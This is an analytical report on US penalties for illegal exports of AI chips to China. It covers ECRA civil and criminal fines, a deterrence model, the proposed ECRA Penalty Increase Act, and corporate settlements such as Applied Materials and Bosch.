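# Raising penalties for illegal exports of AI chips

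## How US law punishes illegal chip exports, and the reasoning for higher penalties

US law forbids exporting the most advanced AI chips to China without a government licence. Developers use these chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia, to train and run large AI models. Smugglers still move large numbers of the chips to China. One proposed response is to raise the maximum penalties so that fines exceed what offenders earn from illegal deals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) sets those penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the detailed rules under ECRA, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS also enforces the rules, working with the Justice Department on criminal cases.

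The EAR cover high-performance AI chips under two control numbers, 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It is an offence to export these chips without the required licence or in breach of its terms. Some sales to China are allowed. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses Washington's decision to let China buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that helps Chinese firms make up part of their shortage of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* predicts that licensed trade will add to the work of enforcement, because someone has to monitor the licence conditions and the pressure to stop unlicensed sales grows.

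Most smuggling happens through diversion, in which someone buys the chips for a permitted country and then moves them to a forbidden one. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes a case that the news site The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100s, then the best AI chip on sale, from a broker in Malaysia for $120 million. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with a local website and email address. Before the chips went to China, he kept them for some weeks in rented space at a Malaysian data centre, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them.

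Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, assess which companies in a chain like this break US law. Nvidia's own sale was lawful because, when they wrote, it needed no licence to supply distributors in most of the likely transit countries. The shell company plainly violates US law, which still applies to the goods abroad. A foreign distributor that sells to the shell company also violates it on paper, but Grunewald and Aird add that a distributor beyond the reach of American courts has little reason to care.

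### Civil and criminal penalties

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4819, provides for civil and criminal penalties. The Commerce Department imposes civil fines itself, after giving notice and the chance of a hearing before the agency. The statutory maximum for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page, and the eCFR's *Effective date of adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still showed the 2025 adjustments in June 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) attributes the unchanged amount to a government shutdown, which prevented publication of the October 2025 price index needed for the next adjustment and led the White House budget office to tell agencies to keep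 the old amounts.

The fixed sum of $374,474 hardly matters for AI chips. An H100 costs about $30,000, so a server with eight of them holds $240,000 worth of chips, and twice that is $480,000. For deals of one server or more, the maximum fine therefore depends on the transaction multiplier, the number by which the law multiplies the value of the deal, currently two. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the full multiplier when it fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million over shipments worth about $126 million.

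The statute lets BIS impose a civil penalty without showing that the violator knew of the violation. In a formal agency hearing, the government ordinarily has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. BIS considers the violator's culpability when it sets the amount, and the Commerce Department may set standards that also weigh the seriousness of the violation and any cooperation in disclosing it.

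BIS uses this power less than it could. Grunewald and Fist report that the agency is reluctant to fine companies without evidence that they knew about the violation. They think the result is perverse, because sellers do only enough checking to stay out of legal trouble and prefer not to learn where their chips end up. In December 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS treat a failure to look into obvious warning signs as a "knowing" violation.

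To secure a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused wilfully broke the rules, or wilfully attempted, conspired or helped to break them. The U.S. Code then allows a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Grunewald and Aird describe prosecutions that each take years of work, and cases that stall because a foreign government will not cooperate or has no extradition treaty with the United States. In 2021, BIS investigations across every kind of controlled good led to 50 convictions, which brought 93 years of imprisonment and only about $2.8 million in fines.

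The $1 million criminal fine is small beside a $120 million order, but two other provisions tie criminal penalties to the size of the deal. One is a general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571(d), which lets a court fine an offender up to twice the gross gain from the crime or twice the loss it caused to somebody else. This alternative applies unless the statute that creates the offence expressly excludes it, which section 4819 does not. The court may set it aside if calculating the gain would unduly complicate sentencing.

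The other provision is forfeiture, which section 4819 makes mandatory on conviction for violating an export control. The offender loses any property used in the crime, the goods themselves, and the gross proceeds. A smuggler who paid $8 million for chips and sold them for $10 million forfeits the full $10 million, although the profit was only $2 million. An offender can therefore lose much more than the $1 million maximum for the basic fine, so it is misleading to complain that ECRA's criminal penalties stop there. The complaint has more force against civil penalties, because the statute provides for no civil forfeiture and only the multiplier makes the penalty rise with the size of the sale.

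Some sanctions involve no money. BIS can revoke a violator's licences and ban it from exporting controlled goods, and after a conviction it can bar the offender from exporting for up to ten years and extend the bar to related companies and people. It can also issue a temporary denial order to stop a violation it believes is imminent. The Entity List restricts buyers: it is a BIS list of foreign organisations to which nobody may export controlled items without a licence. A denial order could be worse than any fine BIS is likely to impose on a company that lives by selling American technology, but it has little effect on a shell company, because the owner can register another.

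David Peters (2026), BIS's head of enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February that ECRA's fines are not enough to punish offenders or to create "a culture of compliance in companies". He compared ECRA's maximum with the roughly $1.2 million per violation available under the Arms Export Control Act, which governs weapons. The comparison supports a higher fixed sum but has little bearing on large chip deals, because ECRA also allows fines of twice a transaction's value, which is more than $1.2 million for any transaction above $600,000. The case for a higher multiplier has to rest instead on how much a smuggler stands to gain and how likely he is to pay a fine.

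### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard form of that argument in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Becker treated the offender as somebody who compares the gain from a crime with its expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Applied to a civil fine under ECRA, the comparison needs four quantities:

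- V, the value of the illegal deal
- r, the share of V that the offender makes as profit
- m, the transaction multiplier
- p, the probability that BIS catches the offender and makes him pay

The deal earns r × V. If BIS always imposes the maximum, the expected penalty is p × m × V. Suppose the offender keeps the profit even when caught, since a civil fine does not take it away. A person who cares only about money, and is neutral about risk, then stays out of the deal when

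p × m × V > r × V, that is, when p > r/m.

With a profit share of one half, the chance of being caught and made to pay must exceed 25% to deter violations under today's multiplier of two. Under the multiplier of four proposed in a bill in Congress, it would need to exceed 12.5%. Doubling the multiplier halves the detection needed for deterrence without adding investigators, which is the main attraction of higher ceilings for an agency as small as BIS.

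V cancels out because the profit and the maximum fine both grow in proportion to the deal. With a flat fine F, the condition becomes p > r × V/F, so the required probability rises with the size of the deal until it passes 100%. At a profit share of one half, a flat fine of $374,474 stops deterring once the deal exceeds about $750,000, or 25 H100s at list price, because even a smuggler who was certain to be caught would still come out ahead. On an order of $120 million, the flat fine would take less than 1% of the profit.

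Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in reported cases sold for a median of 1.3 times the list price. If the smuggler bought at list price and the fine is based on that purchase, the profit share r is about 0.3 and the thresholds fall to 15% and 7.5%. That share is a gross margin, before the costs of shell companies, brokers and shipping. Grunewald and Aird guessed in 2023 that the shell-company route would add about 25% to the cost of each chip, though with enormous uncertainty. At their central estimate, the net profit would be small, and even a small risk of a full fine should deter smugglers. Since smuggling continues, either margins are larger than that or smugglers expect almost never to pay a fine.

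The careless seller needs a slightly different calculation. This firm does not set out to smuggle and merely has to decide whether checking its customers is worth the trouble. Suppose that checks cost c and that, with probability d, they expose a customer who would have diverted the goods. The firm then loses a profitable sale but escapes the risk of a fine, so checking pays when

d × (p × m − r) × V > c.

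To persuade a seller to check its customers, the penalty must cover both the profit lost on refused orders and the cost of the checks, so it must be higher than for a smuggler. The lost profit may be small, however, where chips are scarce. Grunewald and Fist point out that American demand was strong enough for Nvidia to redirect chips from doubtful customers to trustworthy ones. A seller in that position loses almost nothing by refusing a suspicious order, so a fairly modest expected penalty should persuade it to check. Peters made a similar case to Congress, describing penalties as a way to encourage spending on compliance.

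These calculations leave out several deterrents. Prison is the largest, because a company can treat a fine as a business expense but an individual cannot treat 20 years in prison that way. With forfeiture, an offender who surrenders the gross proceeds and also pays a fine of twice the profit loses V + 2 × r × V, which puts the threshold at r/(1 + 2r). At a profit share of one half, that is 25%, the same as for the civil fine at its present multiplier, even without counting prison. Seizing the goods before delivery hurts a smuggler even where no court can reach him. A listed company also risks its reputation and may lose customers when the government accuses it of arming a rival.

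Those omissions make the model understate deterrence, but shell companies make it overstate deterrence. BIS can collect only what a firm has, so a firm whose bank account is empty when investigators arrive pays nothing, whatever the multiplier. Grunewald and Fist estimate that setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while uncovering what it did takes years. For such firms p is close to zero, so doubling m adds almost no deterrence.

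### Detection before severity

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald have written more than any other researchers on stopping chip smuggling. Their first joint paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes four recommendations, none of which concerns penalties. It calls for a registry of exported chips with random inspections, a licence or reporting rule for bulk exports, checks on end users by Southeast Asian governments, and about $57 million a year more for BIS.

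The inspection scheme might improve detection at low cost. If S controlled chips are abroad and smugglers have taken N of them, the number of random inspections needed to find at least one missing chip with confidence q is ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − N/S). For a stock of one million chips, 10,000 of them smuggled, 90% confidence takes 229 inspections. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year. Fist and Grunewald estimate that a full programme, with room for many more inspections, would cost $10–12 million annually. Finding a missing chip only starts an investigation, so the probability of finding one is not yet the p of the deterrence condition, but it gives BIS a name and a last known address, which it otherwise lacks.

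Grunewald and Aird, writing in the same month for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, listed six similar measures, again without higher maximum penalties. These included the registry, a bigger budget, stricter checks by exporters and a joint programme across several agencies. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a response to a BIS request for views, proposed new country groups based on the risk of diversion, along with the registry and random inspections.

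By June 2025 the smuggling looked far larger than it had in 2023, and Grunewald and Fist revised their list without adding penalties to it. They now recommended:

- stronger checks by chip companies and their distributors
- a duty to notify BIS when controlled chips change owner or location abroad
- software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China
- closer work between BIS and the intelligence agencies
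- rewards for whistleblowers, and a right for private people to sue violators and keep part of the penalty
- a BIS budget of $313 million, up from $191 million

They consider the existing maximum penalty high enough. Several reported deals exceeded $100 million, so at the current limit of twice the deal's value, each could have drawn a penalty of more than $200 million, which is more than BIS's whole annual budget. They also calculate that fining smugglers twice the value of 2,100 H100s a year would bring in $126 million and pay for the entire budget increase. Both figures assume that BIS finds a violator with money, imposes the maximum penalty and collects it, which is optimistic if the violator is a Malaysian shell company.

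They argue for more detection because there is so little of it. By their account, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and BIS's enforcement budget in 2024 was $55 million. Smugglers moving 100,000 chips a year at the reported margin would gross about $900 million. Peters's more recent figures look better, with $87 million in funding for fiscal year 2025 against $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures. These totals cover all controlled goods, though, and the penalties and forfeitures measure only what BIS won from the offenders it caught, not the share it missed. Nobody has a good estimate of p for AI chips.

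Higher maximum penalties and better detection may also depend on each other more than the CNAS papers suggest. The whistleblower programme that Grunewald and Fist favour is modelled on the US securities regulator's, which pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalty and has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. On a $120 million deal, a full penalty at today's multiplier of two would yield an informant $24–72 million. A multiplier of four would double that reward, giving a broker or sales manager more reason to report the violation. But the reward comes out of the fine, so it is also limited by what the violator can actually pay.

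## The ECRA Penalty Increase Act

Keith Self, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill (H.R. 5853) to raise ECRA's maximum civil penalties on October 28, 2025, with fellow Texas Republican Michael McCaul. Self calls it the ECRA Penalty Increase Act. The bill's text, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), changes only the paragraph of ECRA that limits civil penalties. Senators John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, and Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, introduced a Senate version with the same figures in June 2026.

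### What the bill would change

The bill raises the fixed maximum penalty from $300,000 to $1.2 million per violation. The new maximum is about 3.2 times today's inflation-adjusted figure of $374,474, and it would also be adjusted for inflation each year.

The bill also raises the transaction multiplier from two to four. The greater of the two limits would still apply.

Both changes apply only to violations committed on or after the day the bill becomes law. In cases BIS is already investigating, it could use the higher maximums only for shipments made from that day on. Investigations of chip diversion take years, so it could be a long time before BIS imposes a fine above today's maximum. The bill might deter sellers sooner, because anyone who filled a suspicious order after it became law would risk the higher fine.

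The higher maximums would apply equally to a distributor that helped a smuggler and one that a smuggler deceived.

The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would not change criminal penalties. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged Congress to increase both civil and criminal penalties for illegal chip exports, but it did not suggest amounts or name a bill that would do so.

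Another House bill, Mackenzie's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would leave maximum penalties unchanged but give the government ten years to bring a civil or criminal export case, instead of the five that federal law generally allows. The extra time could matter a good deal for chip cases, because shell companies take a long time to trace.

### Maximum fines for a chip, a server and a bulk order

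The bill's effect depends on the size of the deal. The table shows the maximum civil penalty for a single violation, using the inflation-adjusted figure for current law. The bulk order is the one a company in eastern China placed with a Malaysian broker.

| Illegal deal | Maximum today | Maximum under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| One chip worth $40,000 | $374,474 (fixed sum) | $1.2 million (fixed sum) |
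| One server worth $300,000 | $600,000 (twice the value) | $1.2 million (fixed sum and four times the value are equal) |
| 2,400 H100s worth $120 million | $240 million (twice the value) | $480 million (four times the value) |

The fixed sum sets the maximum penalty only for small deals, currently those below about $187,000 and, under the bill, those below $300,000. Raising the fixed sum to $100 million would not change the maximum for the bulk order, but raising the multiplier by one would add $120 million.

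Depending on a server's price, the fixed sum can still set the maximum penalty for a single machine. The House China committee describes a case in which prosecutors charged three people with trying to order 750 servers worth $170 million for China through Thai front companies. That comes to about $227,000 a server. For one such server, the maximum would rise from about $453,000 to the new fixed sum of $1.2 million. For the whole order, it would rise from $340 million to $680 million.

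The fixed sum matters more for violations with little or no transaction value, such as making a false statement to BIS or failing to keep records. It would also matter for people who carry a few chips at a time in their luggage.

Because the maximum applies to each violation, it also makes a difference how BIS counts them. Suppose that a smuggler splits an order worth V into n equal shipments and that BIS treats each one as a violation. With a fixed sum F and a multiplier m, the maximum for the whole order is

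the greater of n × F and m × V.

Splitting an order into a few large shipments therefore doesn't change the total maximum penalty, which is the same for ten shipments of $12 million each as for one of $120 million. The total rises only when the shipments are so small that the fixed sum exceeds the amount based on each shipment's value. For this order, that takes more than 640 shipments under present law and more than 400 under the bill. If the smuggler shipped all 2,400 chips separately, the maximum would be about $899 million today and $2.88 billion under the bill.

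Bulk smugglers do not usually work that way. In a Los Angeles case also on the committee's list, the accused allegedly sent chips worth tens of millions of dollars in at least 21 shipments. If the shipments were similar in value, each was worth roughly $1 million or more, well above the level at which the fixed sum would apply.

BIS could also reach a higher total by charging several violations over one shipment, such as the unlicensed export and a false statement in the export filing. Two charges on the $120 million order, each with a maximum penalty of twice the order's value, would already allow $480 million. However, BIS generally charges only one violation per export under its penalty guidelines. Raising the multiplier would allow the larger maximum without changing that practice.

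### The argument from arms exports

Peters, the BIS enforcement chief, made the administration's case for higher penalties in February 2026, four months after Self introduced his bill in the House. His written testimony does not mention the bill or endorse a particular figure. He offered to work with the committee on "the right level of financial penalties".

As part of his argument, Peters told the subcommittee that the volume and complexity of diversion had outgrown the agency's resources and that violators were taking advantage of its small staff. The administration had asked for a 123% increase in enforcement funding, and Peters wanted tougher penalties as well. His argument fits the deterrence condition, at least if the violator can pay. BIS had also just fined Applied Materials the full statutory maximum, so the current limit does sometimes constrain the agency.

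His comparison with the $1.2 million limit for illegal arms exports is weaker, because he left out that the arms rules also have a multiplier. Under 22 CFR 127.10, the State Department can impose a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction if that is more than the fixed sum.

The two regimes therefore differ only for deals below about $600,000. An exporter who illegally sold a $300,000 server would face a maximum penalty of $600,000 under ECRA, compared with about $1.2 million for a weapon of the same price. On a $120 million deal, the maximum is $240 million under both regimes.

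Matching the arms rules would justify the bill's new fixed sum of $1.2 million, which almost certainly comes from those rules, but not its multiplier of four. If the bill passed, the maximum civil fine for an illegal sale of AI chips could be twice that for an illegal sale of missiles of the same value. The higher maximum may be justified because companies sell AI chips in bulk through ordinary commercial distributors, so a diverted shipment may be harder to spot than a diverted weapon. But that is an argument about deterrence, and Peters's comparison doesn't support it.

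### The House China committee's finding

The House China committee's report lists eight findings, the last of which is that weak enforcement and limited penalties "fail to deter violations". According to the committee, smugglers know that criminal violations are very hard to prove, that enforcement is short of resources, and that the rewards have never been higher. The committee also says that ordinary exporters check their customers too little because they know the law tightly caps civil penalties.

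Only the point about exporters supports a higher maximum civil penalty. The problems the committee describes with smugglers call for more investigators and easier proof, and the committee asks Congress for more staff and better coordination at BIS and the Justice Department. All six chip-smuggling cases in its report are criminal, including one in Singapore. BIS could add civil fines in the American cases, but Self's bill would not change the criminal penalties in such cases.

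The evidence on exporters is thin. The committee infers that deterrence is failing because the violations that have come to light are growing in number and size, but investigators could also be catching more people, or Chinese demand could have risen. The committee also does not show that companies skimp on checks because of the statutory cap, when they might simply expect BIS never to fine them. A $240 million cap on a $120 million order is hard to call low, though that description fits better for cheap components and services that support a much more valuable production line. The committee itself points to chipmaking equipment that Chinese companies can divert, upgrade and service for production lines worth billions of dollars. The price of a spare part or a repair visit may be a tiny fraction of the harm, and even four times that price would be small by comparison.

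To make companies more careful, the committee also wants the chief executive of a company seeking certain high-risk export licences to certify personally that the application is complete and accurate, that the company has made reasonable checks, and that its internal controls are reasonably designed to prevent diversion. Knowingly or recklessly making a false certification would bring civil and criminal liability. This might deter an executive who is not worried by fines that the company pays. But it would not cover sales that need no licence, and in 2023 Nvidia needed none to sell to distributors in most transit countries.

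The bills' sponsors argue in more general terms. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025), from Self's office, quotes him describing violations as breaches of national security and promising violators "a price that actually hurts". *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports*, from Senator John Kennedy's office, likewise presents the Senate version as a way to make penalties strong enough to deter. Self's statement is partly about just punishment, and that argument does not depend on whether higher fines deter anyone.

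### Progress and opposition in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 5853 by 44 votes to none on April 22, 2026, without amendment. It approved 21 other bills that day, most of them on export controls, and its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) gives the votes. The ten-year time limit also passed 44 to 0, and a bill to reward whistleblowers passed 43 to 1. Slightly more members opposed placing more BIS officers abroad (41 to 3), modernising the agency's computer systems (39 to 5) and helping companies comply with the law (39 to 5). Higher maximum fines need no new spending, which may be one reason nobody voted against them.

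The full House had not taken up the penalty bill by mid-June, when wtfvote.us' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* still listed the committee vote as the bill's latest action. Kennedy and Kim introduced the Senate version, S. 4883, on June 24 (U.S. Senate, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2026). The Senate referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs the same day, and it was still there in late August, according to BillTrack50's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first.

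The most promising shortcut was the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill. Congress has passed it every year for decades, so members try to attach unrelated measures to it. The House Rules Committee allowed members to offer only the amendments on an approved list. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* sets out all but one of the 320 numbered amendments. Self proposed two of these, one on military chaplains and one requesting a study of China's space capabilities. None of those listed would raise export penalties. The House had passed its bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

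Congressional leaders have instead used the defence bill for other chip measures. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach three of them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least 18 months, the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to track exported chips. Faisal's account does not include the penalty increase, and negotiators had not yet released the final text.

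Public opposition has concentrated on these larger measures. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that the Chinese government had denounced the plan to put them in the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to keep chip controls out of the defence bill for the sake of the American AI chip industry. Neither objection concerns higher fines. The closest argument against the penalty bill comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), who, before Self introduced it, judged the existing maximum penalty high enough and gave priority to detection.

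If Congress passes the defence package as Faisal describes it, more chip sales to China will become illegal, but the maximum civil fine for a large illegal sale will remain twice the sale's value.

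## Applied Materials and other corporate settlements

A higher maximum fine matters only if the current one keeps BIS from charging more. Peters believes companies too often treat BIS's fines as "a mere cost of doing business", a remark the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) quotes in its advice to exporters. Yet Seagate and Bosch, two of the largest recent offenders, paid a quarter of the maximum or less, while Applied Materials paid the full amount.

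### The Applied Materials case

Applied Materials makes machines for chip factories. Its case involved ion implanters rather than AI chips. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The buyer was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put on the Entity List in December 2020. The details come from BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, issued in February 2026. Applied Materials admitted the conduct.

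Until September 2020, Applied built the core of each implanter in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it straight to SMIC. On September 25, BIS informed the company that it now needed a licence for those shipments. Applied had been planning a second route through South Korea since the spring in case such a restriction came. On September 26, a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. Workers in Gloucester would build each machine part of the way, then send it with nearly all the remaining parts to a Korean subsidiary, which finished it, tested it and shipped it to China.

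Applied's trade compliance staff believed that the Korean work "substantially transformed" the machines, so US export rules no longer applied to them. That test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. Applied's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block whenever a machine met their checklist for the customs test. BIS concluded that the implanters had remained American products.

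The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted 56 violations by Applied Materials between November 2020 and July 2022. Of these, 54 were completed shipments, worth about $118.5 million in total, and two were attempted shipments, worth $3.9 million each. The fine of $252,500,300 is exactly twice the combined value of $126,250,150. Applied must also carry out two audits of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China. BIS imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it on condition that the company pays the fine and completes the audits. According to BIS, the employees and executives responsible no longer work at the company. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without taking action.

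The statutory maximum probably limited the fine in this case. Fisher-Owens, an export control lawyer, told the research firm Kharon that BIS seemed to believe big companies ignore small penalties. The fine was about 1% of Applied's $25.8 billion revenue in fiscal year 2022.

The fine is better compared with what Applied stood to lose by obeying the law. Applied expected to lose $112–150 million a year in revenue if it lost SMIC's implanter orders, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. If 30% of that billion was profit, one year of SMIC's business was worth $300 million, more than the maximum fine. The transaction multiplier does not account for this, because it applies only to the goods shipped illegally and not to the customer relationship they protect. A multiplier of four would have allowed a fine of $505 million, which is more than one year's profit at a 30%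 margin but less than two years'.

A company that thinks its shipments are legal doesn't weigh the fine against the profit in this way. A larger possible fine might still have made Applied's managers ask BIS before relying on a convenient legal theory. They knew the agency well, having applied for more than 1,100 licences.

### Seagate, Cadence and TSMC

BIS's largest penalty remains the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023. The company had shipped more than $1.1 billion of hard disk drives to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The maximum penalty was twice the value of the shipments, or over $2.2 billion, so Seagate paid at most 14% of it. The fine equalled about 2.6% of the company's fiscal 2022 revenue of $11.7 billion. Because the fine was so far below the maximum, a higher maximum would have made no obvious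 difference.

Cadence, which makes chip-design software, settled in July 2025 for more than $140 million, of which $95 million went to BIS and the rest to a parallel criminal case. According to a commentary by lawyers on Mondaq, local employees had tried to reroute sales to a customer on the Entity List through front companies. The BIS fine was about 2% of Cadence's 2024 revenue of $4.6 billion, and the combined total was about 3%. When prosecutors act alongside BIS, a company's total payment can exceed the civil maximum.

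The case closest to AI chips involves TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a TSMC chip inside. It matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported, alerted the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024.

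Two people familiar with the resulting US investigation said in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it, according to The Japan Times (2025). The estimate is based on the usual maximum fine of twice the deal's value, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. A $1 billion fine would therefore require at least $500 million in illegal sales, and would equal about 1% of TSMC's 2024 revenue of roughly $90 billion.

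BIS had not imposed the threatened billion-dollar fine on TSMC through at least March 2026, since its annual report, which covers events of that month, ranks the Applied Materials penalty as the second largest in its history. In November 2026, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese chip designers after a new BIS rule stopped manufacturers from relying on a customer's own account of a chip's performance (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). This specific duty to check seems to have worked quickly, though the threat of the fine may have made TSMC more cautious.

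### How BIS calculates a fine

BIS's penalty guidelines, in Supplement No. 1 to Part 766 of the EAR, explain why settlements vary so much. BIS first decides whether a case is egregious, giving most weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, how much it harmed the aims of the controls, and how large and experienced it is. BIS also considers whether the company reported the violation voluntarily. These two decisions set an upper limit on the "base penalty", the starting point for the calculation. In September 2024, BIS removed dollar caps that had kept this limit low in non-egregious cases.

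The table gives the limits as multiples of V, the value of the illegal deal, for deals large enough that the fixed sum does not affect the limit. The last column shows the limits if Congress passes the bill and BIS does not change its guidelines.

| Type of case | Base penalty today | Base penalty under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, voluntarily disclosed | Up to 0.5 × V | Up to 0.5 × V |
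| Not egregious, not disclosed | Up to V | Up to V |
| Egregious, voluntarily disclosed | Up to V | Up to 2 × V |
| Egregious, not disclosed | Up to 2 × V | Up to 4 × V |

BIS can then raise the base penalty for concealment or the involvement of senior managers, or lower it for cooperation, prompt fixes to the compliance programme and a good past record. It can also suspend part of a fine, usually on conditions.

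In a milder case, the German engineering company Bosch sold $72.4 million worth of sensors and software to Huawei without licences between 2020 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026). Its fine of $36.2 million was half the value of the sales, or about a quarter of the maximum. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) attributes a 50% reduction to Bosch's disclosure and cooperation. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, says BIS also gave Bosch credit for stopping the sales as soon as it identified the problem. BIS suspended $3.6 million of the fine to offset profits that Bosch agreed to surrender to the Justice Department.

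The amount fits the table's limit for a disclosed case that is not egregious. Applied's fine fits only the limit for an egregious case that the company did not disclose, because only that limit reaches twice the value of the transactions. Raising the multiplier to four would therefore double the maximum for a case like Applied's. It would not change the starting point for a case like Bosch's unless BIS rewrites its guidelines.

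Ordinary settlements might still rise through bargaining. A company that refuses to settle risks the statutory maximum at a hearing. If it thinks it has an even chance of losing, and cares only about the expected cost, it should accept a settlement of up to V today and up to 2 × V under the bill. The bill would give BIS more leverage over guilty companies, but also over those with a reasonable legal defence. BIS considered Applied's theory about Korean assembly wrong, but no judge ruled on it.

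The guidelines also affect how much a careless company spends on checks. For most of the period of the violations, Bosch, a group with annual revenue of about $90 billion, had one person on its American compliance team working mainly on US export controls. Suppose better staffing would have cost $1 million a year for four years and would certainly have exposed the mistake, and that 30% of the Huawei sales was profit. If Bosch expected a fine equal to the value of the sales, the checks would have paid for themselves only if the chance of a fine exceeded about 36%. That threshold falls to 18% if the company expects a fine of twice the value, and to 9% at four times. But a careless company will expect the larger fines only if it thinks BIS would call its carelessness egregious.

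### Powers that BIS left unused

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, argues that BIS had failed to use the authority it already had. The rules count a violation as "knowing" if the company was aware of a high probability that it would happen, but BIS officials admitted that they had never brought a case on that basis. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's enforcement chief, announced in January 2024 that higher penalties were coming, but the staff found none in the following 11 months. BIS had also reviewed the compliance programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies between fiscal year 2022 and May 2024.

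The Seagate fine came before those 11 months, so BIS had not been quite as timid as the staff implied. But the fine still supports their point, because it was a record and yet no more than 14% of the maximum.

Enforcement has since become much tougher. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress*. Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million, and civil penalties from $10 million to $108 million. BIS also seems to have addressed the complaint about knowledge, because lawyers writing on Mondaq say the Cadence settlement covered violations based on awareness of a high probability.

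Cadence, however, accounts for $95 million of the $108 million civil total. Without it, civil penalties rose only from $10 million to $13 million. BIS completed 53 civil actions in fiscal year 2025. Excluding Cadence, the penalties averaged about $250,000, which is less than the fixed maximum for a single violation. In 2026, Applied and Bosch together added $289 million.

BIS reached these settlements under the existing maximum, so the Senate staff were right that the law already left room for larger penalties. The maximum has little effect on the typical settlement, which is so small that BIS could increase it several times over without new legislation.

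### Honest exporters and voluntary disclosure

Because BIS can fine a company without proving knowledge, higher penalties could also fall on exporters who made an honest mistake. California's Coastal PVA Technology sold SMIC brushes used in chipmaking. It had no formal export compliance policy, and an executive told BIS that the company had not known these sales needed a licence. The Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German company, did not realise that US rules could apply to deliveries within China. According to Kharon, each company settled for roughly $1.5 million.

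CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) warns that official training and outreach for companies have slowed while penalties have risen. BIS staff answered 35,516 enquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15% more than the year before. But answering more enquiries is a poor substitute for outreach, because companies won't ask about rules they have never heard of.

Supporters of higher penalties can reply that the guidelines protect honest exporters, since the bill would not raise the base penalty for non-egregious cases. But this protection is only partial, because BIS decides which cases are egregious, and Applied paid the full maximum even though BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules.

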